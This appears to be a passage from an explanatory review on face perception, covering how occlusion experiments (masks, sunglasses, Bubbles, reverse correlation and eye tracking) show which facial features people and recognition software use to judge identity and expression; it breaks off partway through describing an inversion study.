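# What covering parts of a face shows about identity and intent, in people and in AI systems

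## What can be read from a face, and why cover part of it?

Face perception is the branch of psychology that studies what people infer from one another's faces, such as who someone is, what mood they are in, where they are looking and whether they seem friendly. Researchers often cover part of a face to see which of these judgements get worse. They call this occlusion, whether they use an object such as a mask or edit the photograph. Engineers test face recognition software in much the same way.

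If a woman at a bus stop is wearing a surgical mask, her nose, mouth and chin are hidden, but her eyes, eyebrows, forehead and hair are visible. A friend across the road would probably still recognize her, while a stranger comparing her with her passport photograph would have a harder time. Either of them could see where she was looking, but they would have to guess from the skin around her eyes whether she was smiling. If she wore dark sunglasses instead, they could see her smile but could judge the direction of her gaze only from the turn of her head. How much a covering hides therefore depends on what the observer is trying to find out.

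### Identity and intent

Identity means who the person is, whether or not the observer can name them. Intent means what an observer infers, rightly or wrongly, about a person's attention, emotion, state of mind or likely behaviour.

"Intent" is a broad term, and few researchers study it under that name. Researchers mostly study four judgements separately: gaze direction (where the person is looking), emotional expression (such as fear or anger), mental state (subtler states such as interest or doubt), and character or threat (whether the person looks honest or dangerous).

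Character judgements come closest to "intent" in the everyday sense. In *Faces, people and the brain*, Young (2018) discusses one evolutionary reading, in which judging someone trustworthy means perceiving an intention to help and not to harm, and judging them dominant means perceiving the ability to carry out the intention. People agree surprisingly well about which photographs look trustworthy. Young adds that few researchers would now claim that anyone can validly infer character from a face, though some of these impressions may contain a "kernel of truth".

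### Why psychologists keep the two apart

The division draws heavily on a model that Vicki Bruce and Andrew Young published in 1986. In the model, the brain first encodes how a face looks, then analyses its identity and expression along separate, parallel routes. It identifies familiar faces using "face recognition units", each of which responds to any view of one known person's face but not to that person's voice or name. A stranger's face has no such unit, so the brain processes it differently.

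Young retells the argument for separate routes for recognising identity and expression. People have to recognise a friend whether she is laughing or furious, and they have to recognise fury on anybody's face. A system that confused the two would fail to recognise the friend whenever her expression changed. Most people can also recognise hundreds of faces, perhaps thousands, while most theories put the number of recognisable expressions well below a hundred. Finally, identity stays fixed throughout a conversation, whereas a mood can change in an instant and needs constant watching.

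Reversing light and dark in a photograph, as in a negative, makes identity very hard to recognise but has only a limited effect on recognising expressions, so the two judgements must draw on partly different information. Studies of brain damage give some support to this conclusion. People with prosopagnosia, a loss of the ability to recognise faces, may not recognise close relatives by sight yet cope better with expressions. Young and colleagues tested a woman, DR, who had damage to the amygdala on both sides of the brain after surgery for epilepsy. She recognised familiar faces normally but had particular trouble with expressions of fear and anger.

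DR had the same trouble with fear and anger in voices, so her difficulty was with certain emotions wherever they appeared. That is not the mirror image of a difficulty with faces. In 1986, Bruce and Young interpreted the limited evidence they had as showing roughly such a mirror image, an interpretation Young now calls partly a misrepresentation.

Haxby, Hoffman and Gobbini (2000), in *The distributed human neural system for face perception*, linked this division to brain regions and drew it slightly differently. They separate the invariant aspects of a face, which identify a person, from its changeable aspects, such as gaze, expression and lip movement. In their model, a region of the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, is more involved in processing invariant aspects, while a region in the superior temporal sulcus, a groove along the side, is more involved in processing changeable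 ones. In one experiment behind the model, volunteers in a scanner viewed a series of still faces and attended to either gaze direction or identity. The superior temporal region responded more strongly when they judged whether each face was looking the same way as the one before, and the fusiform region responded more strongly when they judged whether it was the same person.

Experiments with photographs might underestimate what people can tell from a live face. *An Integrated Neural Framework for Dynamic and Static Face Processing* (Bernstein, Erez and colleagues, 2018) cites findings that the face area in the superior temporal sulcus responds much more to moving faces than to still ones, while the fusiform area does not. The risk seems modest for basic emotions, where Young and colleagues found little difference between moving and still versions, and larger for subtle expressions, which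 are easier to see in motion.

### The objection: one face, shared features

The main objection to a clean split between identity and expression is that the same feature can help to show both. The shape of a person's mouth, for example, helps to show who they are and whether they are pleased. Young describes a study in which Andrew Calder and colleagues used principal component analysis to extract the main ways in which a standard set of expression photographs differed. Some of these components mainly distinguished one person from another, some mainly distinguished expressions, and others did both.

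Behavioural evidence also shows that identity and expression interact. With strangers' faces, a change of person can disturb judgements of expression. DR recognised familiar people well but struggled to see that two photographs showed the same stranger when the expressions differed. *Stereotypical Processing of Emotional Faces* describes interactions between emotion and gender at several stages of perception and decision, although the Haxby model separates the two. However, *Concurrent development of facial identity and expression discrimination* cites brain stimulation experiments that support a split. Disrupting the right occipital face area, an early stage in the system, harmed judgements of both identity and expression, while disrupting the right posterior superior temporal sulcus harmed only judgements of expression.

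*Interactions between Identity and Emotional Expression in Face Processing across the Lifespan* treats whether people process identity and expression separately as an open controversy. Calder and Young (2005), in *Understanding the recognition of facial identity and facial expression*, had already judged that the evidence for two separate pathways was weaker than researchers often assumed. Findings from software also hint that the two are not fully separate. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *The Performance of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks in Face Recognition*, review programs that are usually trained only to identify people, and find that these can still infer gender and expression.

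Partial separation, with some shared early processing, fits all of this better than either extreme. It also means that we can't label the mouth an "expression feature" or the nose an "identity feature" in advance, so each judgement has to be tested separately. Character judgements are especially hard to classify because they depend on both stable and changeable features. When Young and colleagues averaged the photographs that people found most approachable, the result was a smiling face, but it also differed from the average of the least approachable photographs in features such as skin tone, age and face shape.

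### Familiar faces, strangers and software

How much a covering hinders recognition depends on who is looking. *Representations for face recognition* (Burton, 2026) describes an experiment in which viewers sorted forty photographs of two Dutch television presenters, twenty of each, by person, without knowing how many people to expect. Viewers in the UK, who had never seen the presenters, made 7.7 piles on average, while Dutch viewers, who knew them, were almost perfect. The UK group hardly ever put both presenters in one pile, but they could not see that very different photographs showed the same person.

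An experiment can test identity in two ways that are easy to confuse. In a recognition task, the observer has to remember whether they have seen a face before, or whose it is. In a matching task, which doesn't rely on memory, the observer sees two photographs side by side and decides whether they show one person or two. *The effect of face masks and sunglasses on identity and expression recognition* (Noyes, Davis and colleagues, 2021) gives a typical error rate of 10 to 20 per cent for matching strangers' faces, and notes that experience does not make passport officers better at it.

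Recognition software matches faces by comparing lists of numbers. It uses a neural network, a program made of many layers of simple units, trained on a large collection of photographs to tell people apart. The early layers run small filters across the image and condense the results, and later layers respond to more and more abstract patterns. A layer near the end produces a list of numbers, often several hundred, called an embedding. Training makes the embeddings of one person's photographs more alike and those of different people less alike. To compare two photographs, the system treats each embedding as an arrow from a common starting point and takes the cosine of the angle between the arrows. For embeddings a and b, this cosine similarity is (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers divided by the product of the arrows' lengths. With only two numbers per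 face, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0. If the score is above a chosen similarity threshold, the system declares a match. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches between strangers but rejects more pairs of photographs of the same person. A mask changes the image and therefore the embedding, which can push the score for two photographs of the same person below the threshold.

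### Covering is not the same as subtracting

Researchers divide the parts of a face into internal features (eyes, eyebrows, nose and mouth) and external features (hair, ears and the outline of the face). Many experiments show only the internal features because hair is easy to change. Everyday coverings can hide both kinds. A surgical mask, for example, covers the nose, the mouth and much of the jawline.

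Covering part of a face also changes how the rest of it looks. Liu and Chen (2018), in *The boundary of holistic processing in the appraisal of facial attractiveness*, had 42 students rate 48 women's faces twice, once with everything outside the face's outline blanked out and once through an oval window that also hid the jawline and hairline. The internal features were identical, yet the students found the faces in the oval more attractive. Further experiments indicated that the effect came mainly from the larger hidden area rather than the oval's neat shape, and faces in the oval were rated no more attractive than faces with nothing covered. Liu and Chen suspect that viewers include the edge of the covering in their impression of the face, even though they can see that it belongs to something else.

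This is a case of holistic processing, in which people perceive a face as a whole, so one part changes how another looks. The usual demonstration is the composite face effect. An experimenter joins the top half of one face to the bottom half of another and asks only about the top half. Noyes and colleagues explain that observers then often report that two identical top halves differ. The effect mostly disappears if the experimenter slides the halves out of alignment.

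For occlusion experiments this is a nuisance. A mask takes away the mouth, and it also takes away the mouth's influence on how the eyes look. An experimenter who sees performance fall cannot tell from the fall alone which loss did the damage. (Some psychologists go further and hold that people recognise a face by the exact layout of its features. Burton rejects this for familiar faces, partly because it concentrates on how viewers tell people apart and neglects how they see that many different photographs show one person.)

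### Needed, enough, or replaceable

An occlusion experiment can support three kinds of conclusion about a part of the face. The part is needed if covering it makes performance worse. It is sufficient if observers can do the task with that part alone. It is redundant if another part can take its place, so covering it does not make performance worse while the other part is visible.

An invented example shows how these differ. Two brothers look the same except that one has thick eyebrows and a square chin, and the other has thin eyebrows and a round chin. Four cousins each have a different combination of thick or thin eyebrows and a square or round chin. An observer who knows them all has to say which brother, or which cousin, is in a photograph, and guesses when unsure.

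| What is visible | Brothers: correct | Cousins: correct |
|---|---|---|
| Eyebrows and chin | 100% | 100% |
| Eyebrows only | 100% | 50% |
| Chin only | 100% | 50% |
| Neither | 50% | 25% |

With the brothers, the eyebrows alone are enough for a perfect score, but covering them does not lower the score because the observer can use the chin instead. An experimenter who only covered the eyebrows would wrongly conclude that they do not matter. With the cousins, the eyebrows are needed, since covering them halves the score, but on their own they get the observer only halfway to a perfect score. The observer and the eyebrows are the same in both cases, and only the set of faces differs. This is one reason why two sound experiments can disagree about which feature matters most.

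To detect a stand-in, the experimenter has to cover both parts at once. In *Face masks versus sunglasses*, Bennetts, Johnson Humphrey and colleagues (2022) had people judge faces with nothing covered, with a mask, with sunglasses, and with both. Masks and sunglasses each made matching worse. But in earlier work by Noyes and colleagues, accuracy stayed well above chance with either one, and Bennetts and colleagues take this as a sign that people make flexible use of whatever remains visible. So real faces seem to fall between the brothers and the cousins.

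Even a part of the face that carries a lot of information may be of little use to an observer who sees it alone. Chronicle, Chan and colleagues (1995) point out in *You can tell by the nose* that nose measurements are among the best for separating male from female faces statistically, yet several investigators had found that sex was hard to judge from the nose alone. Those investigators had shown noses only from the front, which may hide the differences that matter. A failure to show that a part is sufficient may therefore be due to the angle from which it was shown.

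Testing every combination of covered and visible parts quickly becomes impractical, since ten parts give 1,024 versions of a single photograph. Researchers also have to decide beforehand where each part begins and ends. Methods such as Bubbles, which reveals random patches of a face, avoid that decision.

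## How do experiments find out which parts of a face are used?

In the simplest experiments, researchers cover one part of a photographed face to test whether it is needed, or show only that part to test whether it is sufficient. Either way, the result applies to the whole region they chose. If a strip over the eyes also hides the eyebrows, the loss of either could explain a fall in accuracy, and researchers need another experiment with a narrower strip to find out which.

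Covering a face in small pieces can help show which parts viewers use. *Effects of diagnostic regions on facial emotion recognition* (Kim, Cho and Kim, 2022) describes a study in which researchers hid expressive faces behind tiles and removed the tiles in a random order until the viewer recognised the emotion. The researchers then worked out how much each tile had contributed. Viewers could not choose which tiles to remove, so the study could not show what people look for when they have a choice.

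### A window that the viewer moves

Kim and colleagues let viewers choose which part of a face to see. They showed 23 Korean students faces too blurred for anyone to make out the emotion. The students used a mouse to move a small clear window over each face, revealing only one feature at a time. A computer recorded the window's position 60 times a second, and each student pressed a key as soon as she recognised the emotion.

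Kim and colleagues used these records to calculate how much time the students spent on the eyes and on the mouth, correcting for the different sizes of the two regions. They also noted where the window was in roughly the last twentieth of a second before the key press. Students recognised an emotion faster when they spent more of their search on the region that earlier research had linked to it.

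The moving-window method blurs all of the face except the region a viewer is inspecting, and measures which regions people choose to inspect. Without the blur, they would pick up a good deal from the corner of the eye. But the time spent on a region is ambiguous, since a viewer may linger on the mouth because it is informative or because she can't make sense of it. Viewers also have to inspect the features one at a time, so the method cannot show how people combine two features at a glance.

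### Bubbles

Gosselin and Schyns (2001), in *Bubbles*, introduced a method in which a computer reveals random patches of a face, so neither the viewer nor the experimenter chooses which parts are shown. After many trials, the experimenter works out which patches were associated with correct answers. Gosselin (2017), in *Fifteen years of research in high-level vision with classification images*, calls it a "brute-force" technique.

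Bubbles can also separate coarse detail from fine. A photograph is mathematically a sum of striped patterns of light and dark, some broad and some narrow. A pattern's spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles that fit across the face. Low frequencies carry blurred shapes, and high frequencies carry details such as eyelashes.

Bonnar, Schyns and Gosselin (2001), in *Understanding Visual Categorization from the Use of Information*, used the method as follows:

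1. The computer splits a greyscale face into six bands of spatial frequency, the finest at 90 cycles per face and each of the others at half the frequency of the next finer one. The coarsest band stays visible throughout as a background, because an earlier study had found that it contains nothing that identifies a face.
2. The computer lays a grey mask over each of the other five bands and opens holes in it at random places. These holes are the bubbles. They have soft edges that follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve. Finer bands get smaller holes, so that every hole shows three cycles, and more of them, so that the visible area stays about the same.
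3. The computer adds the bands back together into one patchy picture, and the observer gives an answer.
4. The number of bubbles goes up or down to hold the observer at 75 per cent correct. An observer who was always right, or always guessing, would give the experimenter nothing to compare.
5. For each band, the computer adds up the masks from the correct trials, adds up the masks from all trials, and divides the first sum by the second at every point. The result is the share of correct answers among the trials that showed that point.
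6. The experimenter tests whether the share at each point is further above 0.75 than luck would explain. The points that pass are diagnostic.

In an invented example with only two patches, an observer completes 100 trials and gets 75 right. She can see the eyes on 40 trials and the mouth on 40.

| Part | Correct when visible | Correct when hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 34 of 40 (0.85) | 41 of 60 (0.68) |
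| Mouth | 30 of 40 (0.75) | 45 of 60 (0.75) |

The observer answered 30 of 40 trials correctly when she could see the mouth, but she did equally well when she could not, so seeing it made no difference. Seeing the eyes raised her score from 0.68 to 0.85, so only the eyes count as diagnostic. Even that result would fail the test in step 6, because luck alone would produce a gap this large in more than one in twenty such experiments. If the same proportions held over 1,000 trials, luck would very rarely produce such a gap, which is why Bubbles experiments run to hundreds of trials per person.

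Random patches also work when one feature can stand in for another. The two brothers differ in both eyebrows and chin. Bubbles would sometimes show each of these features without the other, so both would appear on the map.

Vinette and colleagues adapted the method to study when people use each feature as well as where it lies. Judgements of character need a different calculation because nobody can say which answers are correct. In *The dual nature of the human face*, Robinson, Blais and colleagues (2014) had 50 people rate the trustworthiness of 300 computer-generated faces, first through bubbles and then in full, and ran the same procedure for dominance. For each face, they put both ratings on a common scale, subtracted the full-face rating from the bubbles rating, and used the difference to weight the patches. A region that tended to be visible when ratings went up therefore got a positive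 score.

### The same faces, three judgements

Bonnar and colleagues used Bubbles to compare three judgements: who a person is, whether the face is male or female, and whether it is expressive or not. *Show me the features! Understanding recognition from the use of visual information* (Schyns, Bonnar and Gosselin, 2002) is a journal version of the work. Forty-five students at the University of Glasgow took part, 15 for each judgement. All saw the same ten faces, five men and five women, each with a neutral and a happy expression. Before the experiment, every student learned the ten names until they could go through all the faces twice without a mistake. Each student then completed 1,000 trials, and the researchers analysed the last 500.

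| Judgement | Average number of bubbles | What the students used | Most useful detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 33 | Both eyes and the mouth at every scale, and the chin | 11 to 22 cycles per face |
| Gender | 20 | Mainly the eye on the left of the picture, and the mouth except in fine detail | 6 to 22 cycles per face |
| Expressive or not | 15 | The mouth at every scale, with little use of the eyes or chin | 6 to 11 cycles per face |

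Overall, the nose mattered less than the eyes and mouth. The three groups differed most in the finest band, where the identity group used the eyes, mouth and chin, the gender group used one eye, and the expression group used the mouth. In the coarsest band the researchers mapped, all three groups used much the same rough layout of features.

The researchers used the same faces throughout, and everyone had learned the same names, so the difference must come from the judgement they were asked to make. If the researchers had tested identity with one set of photographs and expression with another, the photographs themselves could have produced the difference, just as the brothers and the cousins give different answers about eyebrows.

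The gap between 33 and 15 bubbles partly reflects the number of possible answers. A student who guesses will name the right person one time in ten but will get the gender right half the time, so reaching 75 per cent is harder for identity regardless of how much of the face it requires. The researchers had given all the faces a standard hairstyle, so the experiment did not test the role of hair. The expressive faces were all happy, so the result for the mouth may not hold for fear or anger.

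### What the faces offer and what people take

The clues a picture of a face offers depend on the judgement being made. A smile, for example, changes the mouth a lot and the nose only a little. If people rely on the mouth to spot a smile, they may be choosing it over other good clues, or there may be few other clues to use. A map of how much people's performance depends on each part of the face cannot distinguish between these explanations.

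Researchers separate them with an ideal observer, a program that uses all the information in a set of images and so provides a benchmark for people. Bonnar and colleagues wrote one for each judgement. It compared what was visible through the bubbles with its stored pictures, viewed through the same bubbles, and chose the closest match. The program was far too accurate, so they added visual noise to the pictures to lower its accuracy to 75 per cent. They then mapped the regions that helped the program, as they had for the students.

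The two sets of maps agreed only partly, so the students were not just using whatever differed most between the pictures. A region that helps the program but not the students contains information the students don't use. However, the comparison is limited because the program was a rough benchmark. Bonnar and colleagues had deliberately biased it towards the regions that varied most between categories, and it treated the faces as plain images, without representing eyes or mouths as such.

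### Reverse correlation with visual noise

In reverse correlation, the experimenter leaves the whole face in view and adds random speckle, like the static on an old television. The speckle sometimes darkens an eyebrow or lightens the chin. Over thousands of trials, the experimenter can find out which of these changes made the observer more likely to give one answer or the other.

Suppose that the observer has to say whether a face is X or Y. Write N_XY for the average speckle on trials where the face was X and the observer answered Y, and likewise for the other combinations. The classification image is then

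C = (N_XX + N_YX) − (N_XY + N_YY)

The calculation subtracts the speckle that went with the answer Y from the speckle that went with the answer X. It ignores whether the answers were right, so it picks up features that mislead the observer as well as features that help, while the Bubbles method picks out only those that help.

Murray and Gold (2004), in *Troubles with bubbles*, worked out how the classification image and the Bubbles map are related for a simple model observer. The model has a template T that gives each point in the image a weight. It multiplies the brightness of each point by its weight, adds up the results, adds random error, and answers X if the total is high enough. For this observer, the classification image is proportional to T. The Bubbles map, apart from constants and blurring from the patches, recovers only T × (I_X − I_Y), the weight at each point multiplied by the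 difference in brightness between the two faces there.

In a made-up example, an observer gives the eyes a weight of 2, the forehead 1 and the chin 0. The two faces differ by 3 at the eyes, 0 at the forehead and 4 at the chin. Reverse correlation would recover the weights 2, 1 and 0. Bubbles would recover each weight multiplied by the difference, which gives 6, 0 and 0. It would miss the forehead, which influences the observer even though the faces don't differ there. The chin is the most informative region, but neither method would detect it because this observer ignores it. Only an ideal observer would show that the chin is useful.

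Murray and Gold concluded that reverse correlation is generally preferable. Gosselin and Schyns replied that Murray and Gold's model observer was too simple to set standards for research on visual categorisation. Murray and Gold had called the model a useful first approximation, and it seems fair to use it that way. The invented case still shows that the two methods measure different things, even though people are not linear templates.

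Kuuramo and Kurki (2025) point out in *Facial feature representations in visual working memory* that reverse correlation with speckle needs a great many trials, because speckle makes only small local changes, which often do little to alter how a face looks. They varied whole features instead. Their program blended pairs of faces from a set of 40, mixing each of seven features by a separate random amount, so that a face could have one person's eyes and mostly another person's jaw. Twenty people saw one blended face, waited one or four seconds, saw a second, and said whether the two showed the same person. They then calculated how strongly a change in each feature predicted the answer "different".

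The eyes had the most influence. A near-optimal program weighted the features similarly, but gave the eyes somewhat less weight than people did and the other features more. People are therefore largely right to rely on the eyes, which contain a lot of information, but they rely on them slightly too much. Because there were 40 faces, participants are unlikely to have simply learned the quirks of particular pictures, as they might have with the ten faces used in Glasgow. The task tested short-term memory, though, so the weights might differ for a face that is still in view.

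### Do patches change how people see a face?

The most persistent objection to Bubbles is that people may normally perceive a face as a whole (holistic processing), and that showing them only small, scattered patches may prevent this. The map would then show how people cope with fragments and might be a poor guide to how they see complete faces.

Recent work on the composite face effect gives some support to this worry. *Breakdown of holistic face processing with vertical displacement* describes an earlier finding that moving the two halves of a face apart by half the face's width disrupted holistic processing, but moving them apart by a quarter of the width did not. The paper attributes the disruption to a failure of perceptual grouping, in which the halves no longer look like parts of one object. Isolated patches on a grey background might fail to group for the same reason. But the patches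 in a Bubbles picture stay in their usual places, and a blurred view of the whole face remains visible behind them.

Murray and Gold tested whether patches change people's strategies, using simple shapes instead of faces. Their pattern had four discs, each with a wedge missing, at the corners of an invisible square. Turning the discs slightly made the pattern "fat" or "thin", and the observer had to say which it was. In one version, all the wedges pointed the same way. Eight people in earlier experiments had seen that whole pattern through speckle, and each had relied on a single disc. The three students who saw it through bubbles relied on two or three discs, apparently using whichever piece was visible.

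The same could easily happen with faces. Someone who normally tells the two brothers apart by their eyebrows may turn to the chin when the patches hide the eyebrows. Because Bubbles also picks up stand-ins, it would then mark both features as diagnostic, although this person never uses the chin when the whole face is in view.

Gosselin and Schyns anticipated part of the problem in their original work. They compared whole faces with faces that showed only the diagnostic regions, and people identified both about equally well. People did much worse with faces that showed only the other regions. This is good evidence that the diagnostic regions are sufficient for identification. Murray and Gold note that it is weak evidence that people use exactly those regions in a whole face, since people would do as well with a picture containing several interchangeable features as with one containing the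 single feature they prefer. Gosselin and Schyns had also equalised the total contrast of the pictures, which made the diagnostic regions stand out more when they appeared alone.

In their later defence, Gosselin and Schyns reported that observers used roughly similar strategies for faces under Bubbles and reverse correlation, and added that people often see partly hidden objects in daily life. Murray and Gold (2004), in *Reply to Gosselin and Schyns*, disputed the calculation behind the comparison and answered that everyday objects usually have one large part hidden, whereas a Bubbles picture has about 25 small holes. They also argued that finding the patches harmless in one task does not show that they are harmless in general. They are right, but the same limit applies to their own experiment, which showed that patches can change strategies but did not show that this happens with faces.

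Robinson and colleagues tested their maps more directly, on faces that were almost entirely visible. They raised or lowered the contrast of the regions on their Bubbles map relative to the rest of the face, and showed the results to 20 new people. Ratings of trustworthiness and dominance moved in the direction the maps predicted, both for computer-generated faces and for photographs of real people, so for these two judgements the maps were more than a side effect of the patches.

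Similar evidence exists for judging whether a face is male or female. In *Inducing the use of right eye enhances face-sex categorization performance*, Faghel-Soubeyrand, Dupuis-Roy and Gosselin tested 140 people with Bubbles. Those who relied more on the eye and eyebrow on the right of the picture did better, while those who relied on the left did worse. When the researchers then induced people to use the right eye, their performance improved. The Glasgow students had mainly used the left eye for the same judgement, so a map of what people use on average does not necessarily show what works best.

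Another reply is that holistic processing may not involve different information at all. Turning a face upside down makes it much harder to recognise, which many psychologists attribute to a loss of holistic processing. In *Does face inversion change spatial frequency tuning?* (2010), Willenbockel, Fiset and colleagues adapted Bubbles to reveal random spatial frequencies, or levels of detail, across the inner face instead of patches. Accuracy was 24 per cent higher for upright faces, but people used almost exactly the same frequencies in both positions. Willenbockel and colleagues infer that people use the same information either way but are more sensitive to it when the face is upright. This doesn't settle the dispute, because people can use the same levels of detail and still combine the features differently. It is also hard to say what would settle it, because researchers have no agreed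 definition of holistic processing, according to *Mapping Face Recognition Information Use across Cultures*.

It is safest to read a Bubbles map as showing which parts of a face people can use when they have to. Further tests, like the one with nearly complete faces, are needed to show that people use those parts when they see the whole face.

### Looking at a part is not the same as using it

An eye tracker can record where people look on an intact face, which avoids the trouble with patches. But people see some detail well away from where they are looking, and they can look straight at something without using it.

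*A preference to look closer to the eyes* describes Peterson and Eckstein's finding that people's first glance at a face typically lands on a featureless patch of skin just below the eyes. For about one person in ten, the preferred point is nearer the mouth. When experimenters make people keep their gaze on various points down the middle of a face, people perform best at their own preferred point. An ideal observer with human-like vision, sharp in the centre and blurred towards the edges, also does best when it looks just below the eyes. The skin there doesn't help to tell people apart, but looking there lets an observer see several features at once.

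Where people look also depends on where they were looking before. Arizpe, Kravitz and colleagues (2012), in *Start Position Strongly Influences Fixation Patterns during Face Processing*, had 20 people study and then recognise faces, starting each trial with their gaze above, below, to the left of, to the right of or at the centre of the features. Most of the first five fixations (the pauses between eye movements) fell around the eyes wherever people started, but people tended to look at the features furthest from where they started. Many studies report that viewers favour the eye on the left of the picture, but viewers in this study favoured the right one when they started on the left. A map of fixations can therefore show roughly which region attracts the gaze, but its finer details may come from the experiment's set-up.

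*Culture Shapes How We Look at Faces* reported that Western observers looked mainly at the eyes and partly at the mouth, while East Asian observers looked more at the centre of the face. It concluded that the two groups used different information. Caldara, Zhou and Miellet (2010) tested that conclusion in *Putting Culture Under the ‘Spotlight’ Reveals Universal Information Use for Face Recognition*. They used eye tracking to show 30 Western and 30 Chinese observers faces through a soft-edged window that followed their gaze and hid the rest of the face. After learning the faces, observers had to pick them out from among new ones. The expressions were changed so that observers could not simply match pictures.

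The opening was 2, 5 or 8 degrees of visual angle wide. With the two smaller sizes, an observer who looked at the nose could see neither the eyes nor the mouth, and both groups looked mainly at the eyes. With the largest, both eyes and the mouth were visible from the nose, and the Chinese observers went back to looking at the nose. The two groups recognised the faces equally well.

The most likely explanation is that the Chinese observers had been using the eyes all along, while looking elsewhere on the face. Caldara and colleagues conclude more broadly that people everywhere rely on the same information. The experiment doesn't quite show that, because a small opening, like scattered patches, may push people into a strategy they would not otherwise choose. With the smallest opening, observers also looked at the eyes just as much when they answered wrongly as when they answered correctly.

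In *Super-recognizers sample visual information of superior computational value for facial recognition*, Dunn, Varela and colleagues (2025) used eye-movement records from super-recognisers, people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces, and from other people as they learned new faces. They reconstructed the image that had reached each person's retina and gave these reconstructions to nine neural networks trained to identify faces. All nine matched faces more accurately with the information from super-recognisers than with the information from other people. Part of the super-recognisers' advantage may therefore lie in where they look, although the networks' results show only how useful that information could be, and a person's brain may use a different part of it.

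## Which inner features do people use to recognise a person?

People recognise a face seen from the front mainly by the eye region, which includes the eyes, the eyebrows and the skin around them. In experiments going back to the 1970s, this region mostly ranks first, followed by the mouth and then the nose. The Glasgow students who named faces through bubbles also used both eyes, along with the mouth and chin. It is less clear whether people favour the eyes because they contain the most information about who someone is or simply out of habit.

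### The first quarter of a second

Vinette, Gosselin and Schyns (2004), in *Spatio-temporal dynamics of face recognition in a flash*, adapted Bubbles to find out when people use each feature. Ten students in Montreal learned to identify ten people from 30 greyscale photographs, which showed each person looking neutral, happy and angry. They then saw the photographs as films lasting 282 milliseconds (ms), in which soft-edged holes opened and closed at random places and times. One film might show the left eye first and the chin last. Each student completed 5,100 trials over ten sessions, with about 75 per cent of answers correct.

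Seeing the eye on the left of the picture helped from about 47 ms into the film, and both eyes helped from about 94 ms. The nose, cheeks and forehead almost never made a difference. These times are when the film showed each eye, and the brain presumably used the information somewhat later. They are approximate because each hole took several frames to open and close.

All the faces were lit from the same side, so one half of each photograph had more shadows and perhaps more information. Vinette and colleagues therefore flipped the photographs left to right on half the trials. The students still favoured the left eye on average, though two of the ten started with the right eye. The preference must therefore come from the viewers. Vinette and colleagues attribute it to the brain's right hemisphere, which receives the left half of what a person sees and seems to process faces more efficiently.

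### A habit that grows with practice

To test whether the eyes were simply the most informative part of these faces, Vinette and colleagues ran an ideal observer on 76,500 trials with the same photographs. This program was given every photograph and the position of every hole. It relied on the sides of the face and, to a lesser extent, the eyes.

Between the first session and the last, the number of holes the students needed fell from 244 to 84, so they became much better at the task. Over the same period, their maps grew more and more like that of an imaginary observer who uses only the eyes, while their resemblance to the ideal observer hardly changed.

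Over thousands of trials with feedback, the students got better at what they were already doing. If they had simply looked for whatever best separated the faces in front of them, they should have shifted towards the sides of the face. Their approach looks like a habit from recognising people in daily life.

People may have good reason to make little use of the sides of a face. Ten faces with a standard hairstyle may happen to differ there in ways that would not help to identify anyone else. A program that stores 30 photographs perfectly can use those differences, but a person who will meet thousands of faces has little reason to learn them.

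Nine of the ten students made some use of scattered points at the sides of the face, but the points varied so much from one student to the next that they disappeared from the average. Some may be flukes, because about one point in twenty would pass the statistical test by chance. But chance should have produced points on the nose and cheeks just as often, and few appeared there.

One student, MA, hardly used the eyes and relied on a few points along the outline of the face. Given enough holes, MA was as accurate as everyone else, so the eyes were not strictly needed even in this task.

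Lamontagne, Ledrou-Paquet and colleagues (2026) tested longer practice in *How does face recognition improve?* Four people completed 12,000 trials with the same ten faces, which they also studied every day. The eyes were the most useful feature throughout, at every level of detail. Accuracy depended on them even more in the last session than in the first, especially in fine detail. The group was very small, but the result agrees with the one from Montreal in that practice strengthened an existing preference for the eyes.

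### Eyes or eyebrows?

The eyes and eyebrows are so close together that a Bubbles map may not separate them. Sadr, Jarudi and Sinha (2003), in *The role of eyebrows in face recognition*, tested them separately by removing either the eyes or the eyebrows from familiar faces. Removing the eyebrows made the faces much harder to recognise, and significantly harder than removing the eyes did. Sadr and colleagues concluded that eyebrows may matter at least as much as eyes.

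The odd look of faces without eyebrows is unlikely to explain the result on its own, because faces without eyes also look odd and people recognised them better.

*The role of eyebrows in identifying faces with sunglasses* (Or, Ang and colleagues, 2026) compared bare faces, faces in small sunglasses that hid only the eyes, and faces in big sunglasses that also hid the eyebrows. In each condition, observers studied 21 faces, each shown twice for two seconds. They then saw 42 faces for about a third of a second each and said which ones they had seen before.

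Or and colleagues scored the answers with d′ ("d-prime"), a standard measure of how well someone tells old items from new:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of studied faces that the observer correctly calls "old", and F is the share of new faces that the observer wrongly calls "old". The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. An observer with H = 84% and F = 16% scores about 1 − (−1) = 2. An observer who calls half of the studied faces and half of the new faces "old" scores 0. Saying "old" often therefore doesn't earn a high score by itself.

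Sunglasses lowered recognition sensitivity (d′) whether they appeared on the faces during study, during the test or both. Leaving the eyebrows visible did not help significantly. Observers did not ignore the eyebrows, though, since they performed worse when faces they had studied in big sunglasses reappeared in small ones that showed the eyebrows.

The two experiments tested different things, so their results need not conflict. Sadr and colleagues tested whether people need the eyebrows when they can see the eyes. Or and colleagues tested whether the eyebrows can make up for the loss of the eyes when sunglasses hide them. Eyebrows could easily be important when the eyes are visible but of little use when they are hidden. Sadr and colleagues also used familiar faces, whereas the observers in the sunglasses experiment had seen each face for only four seconds in total, which may be too short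 to learn someone's eyebrows. The case for eyebrows is therefore strongest for familiar people whose eyes are visible.

### Upright and upside-down faces

People recognise upside-down faces less well than upright ones, although Willenbockel and colleagues found that they use almost the same levels of detail for both. In *Inversion Leads to Quantitative, Not Qualitative, Changes in Face Processing*, Sekuler, Gaspar and colleagues (2004) used reverse correlation to test whether people also use the same parts of the face.

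Seven observers took part. On each trial, an observer saw one of two faces through random speckle for half a second, then picked it out from clear pictures of both. Some observers worked with a pair of women, some with a pair of men, and some with both. Each completed 10,000 trials with a pair upright and another 10,000 with it upside down. The contrast of the faces was set so that observers answered about 71 per cent correctly.

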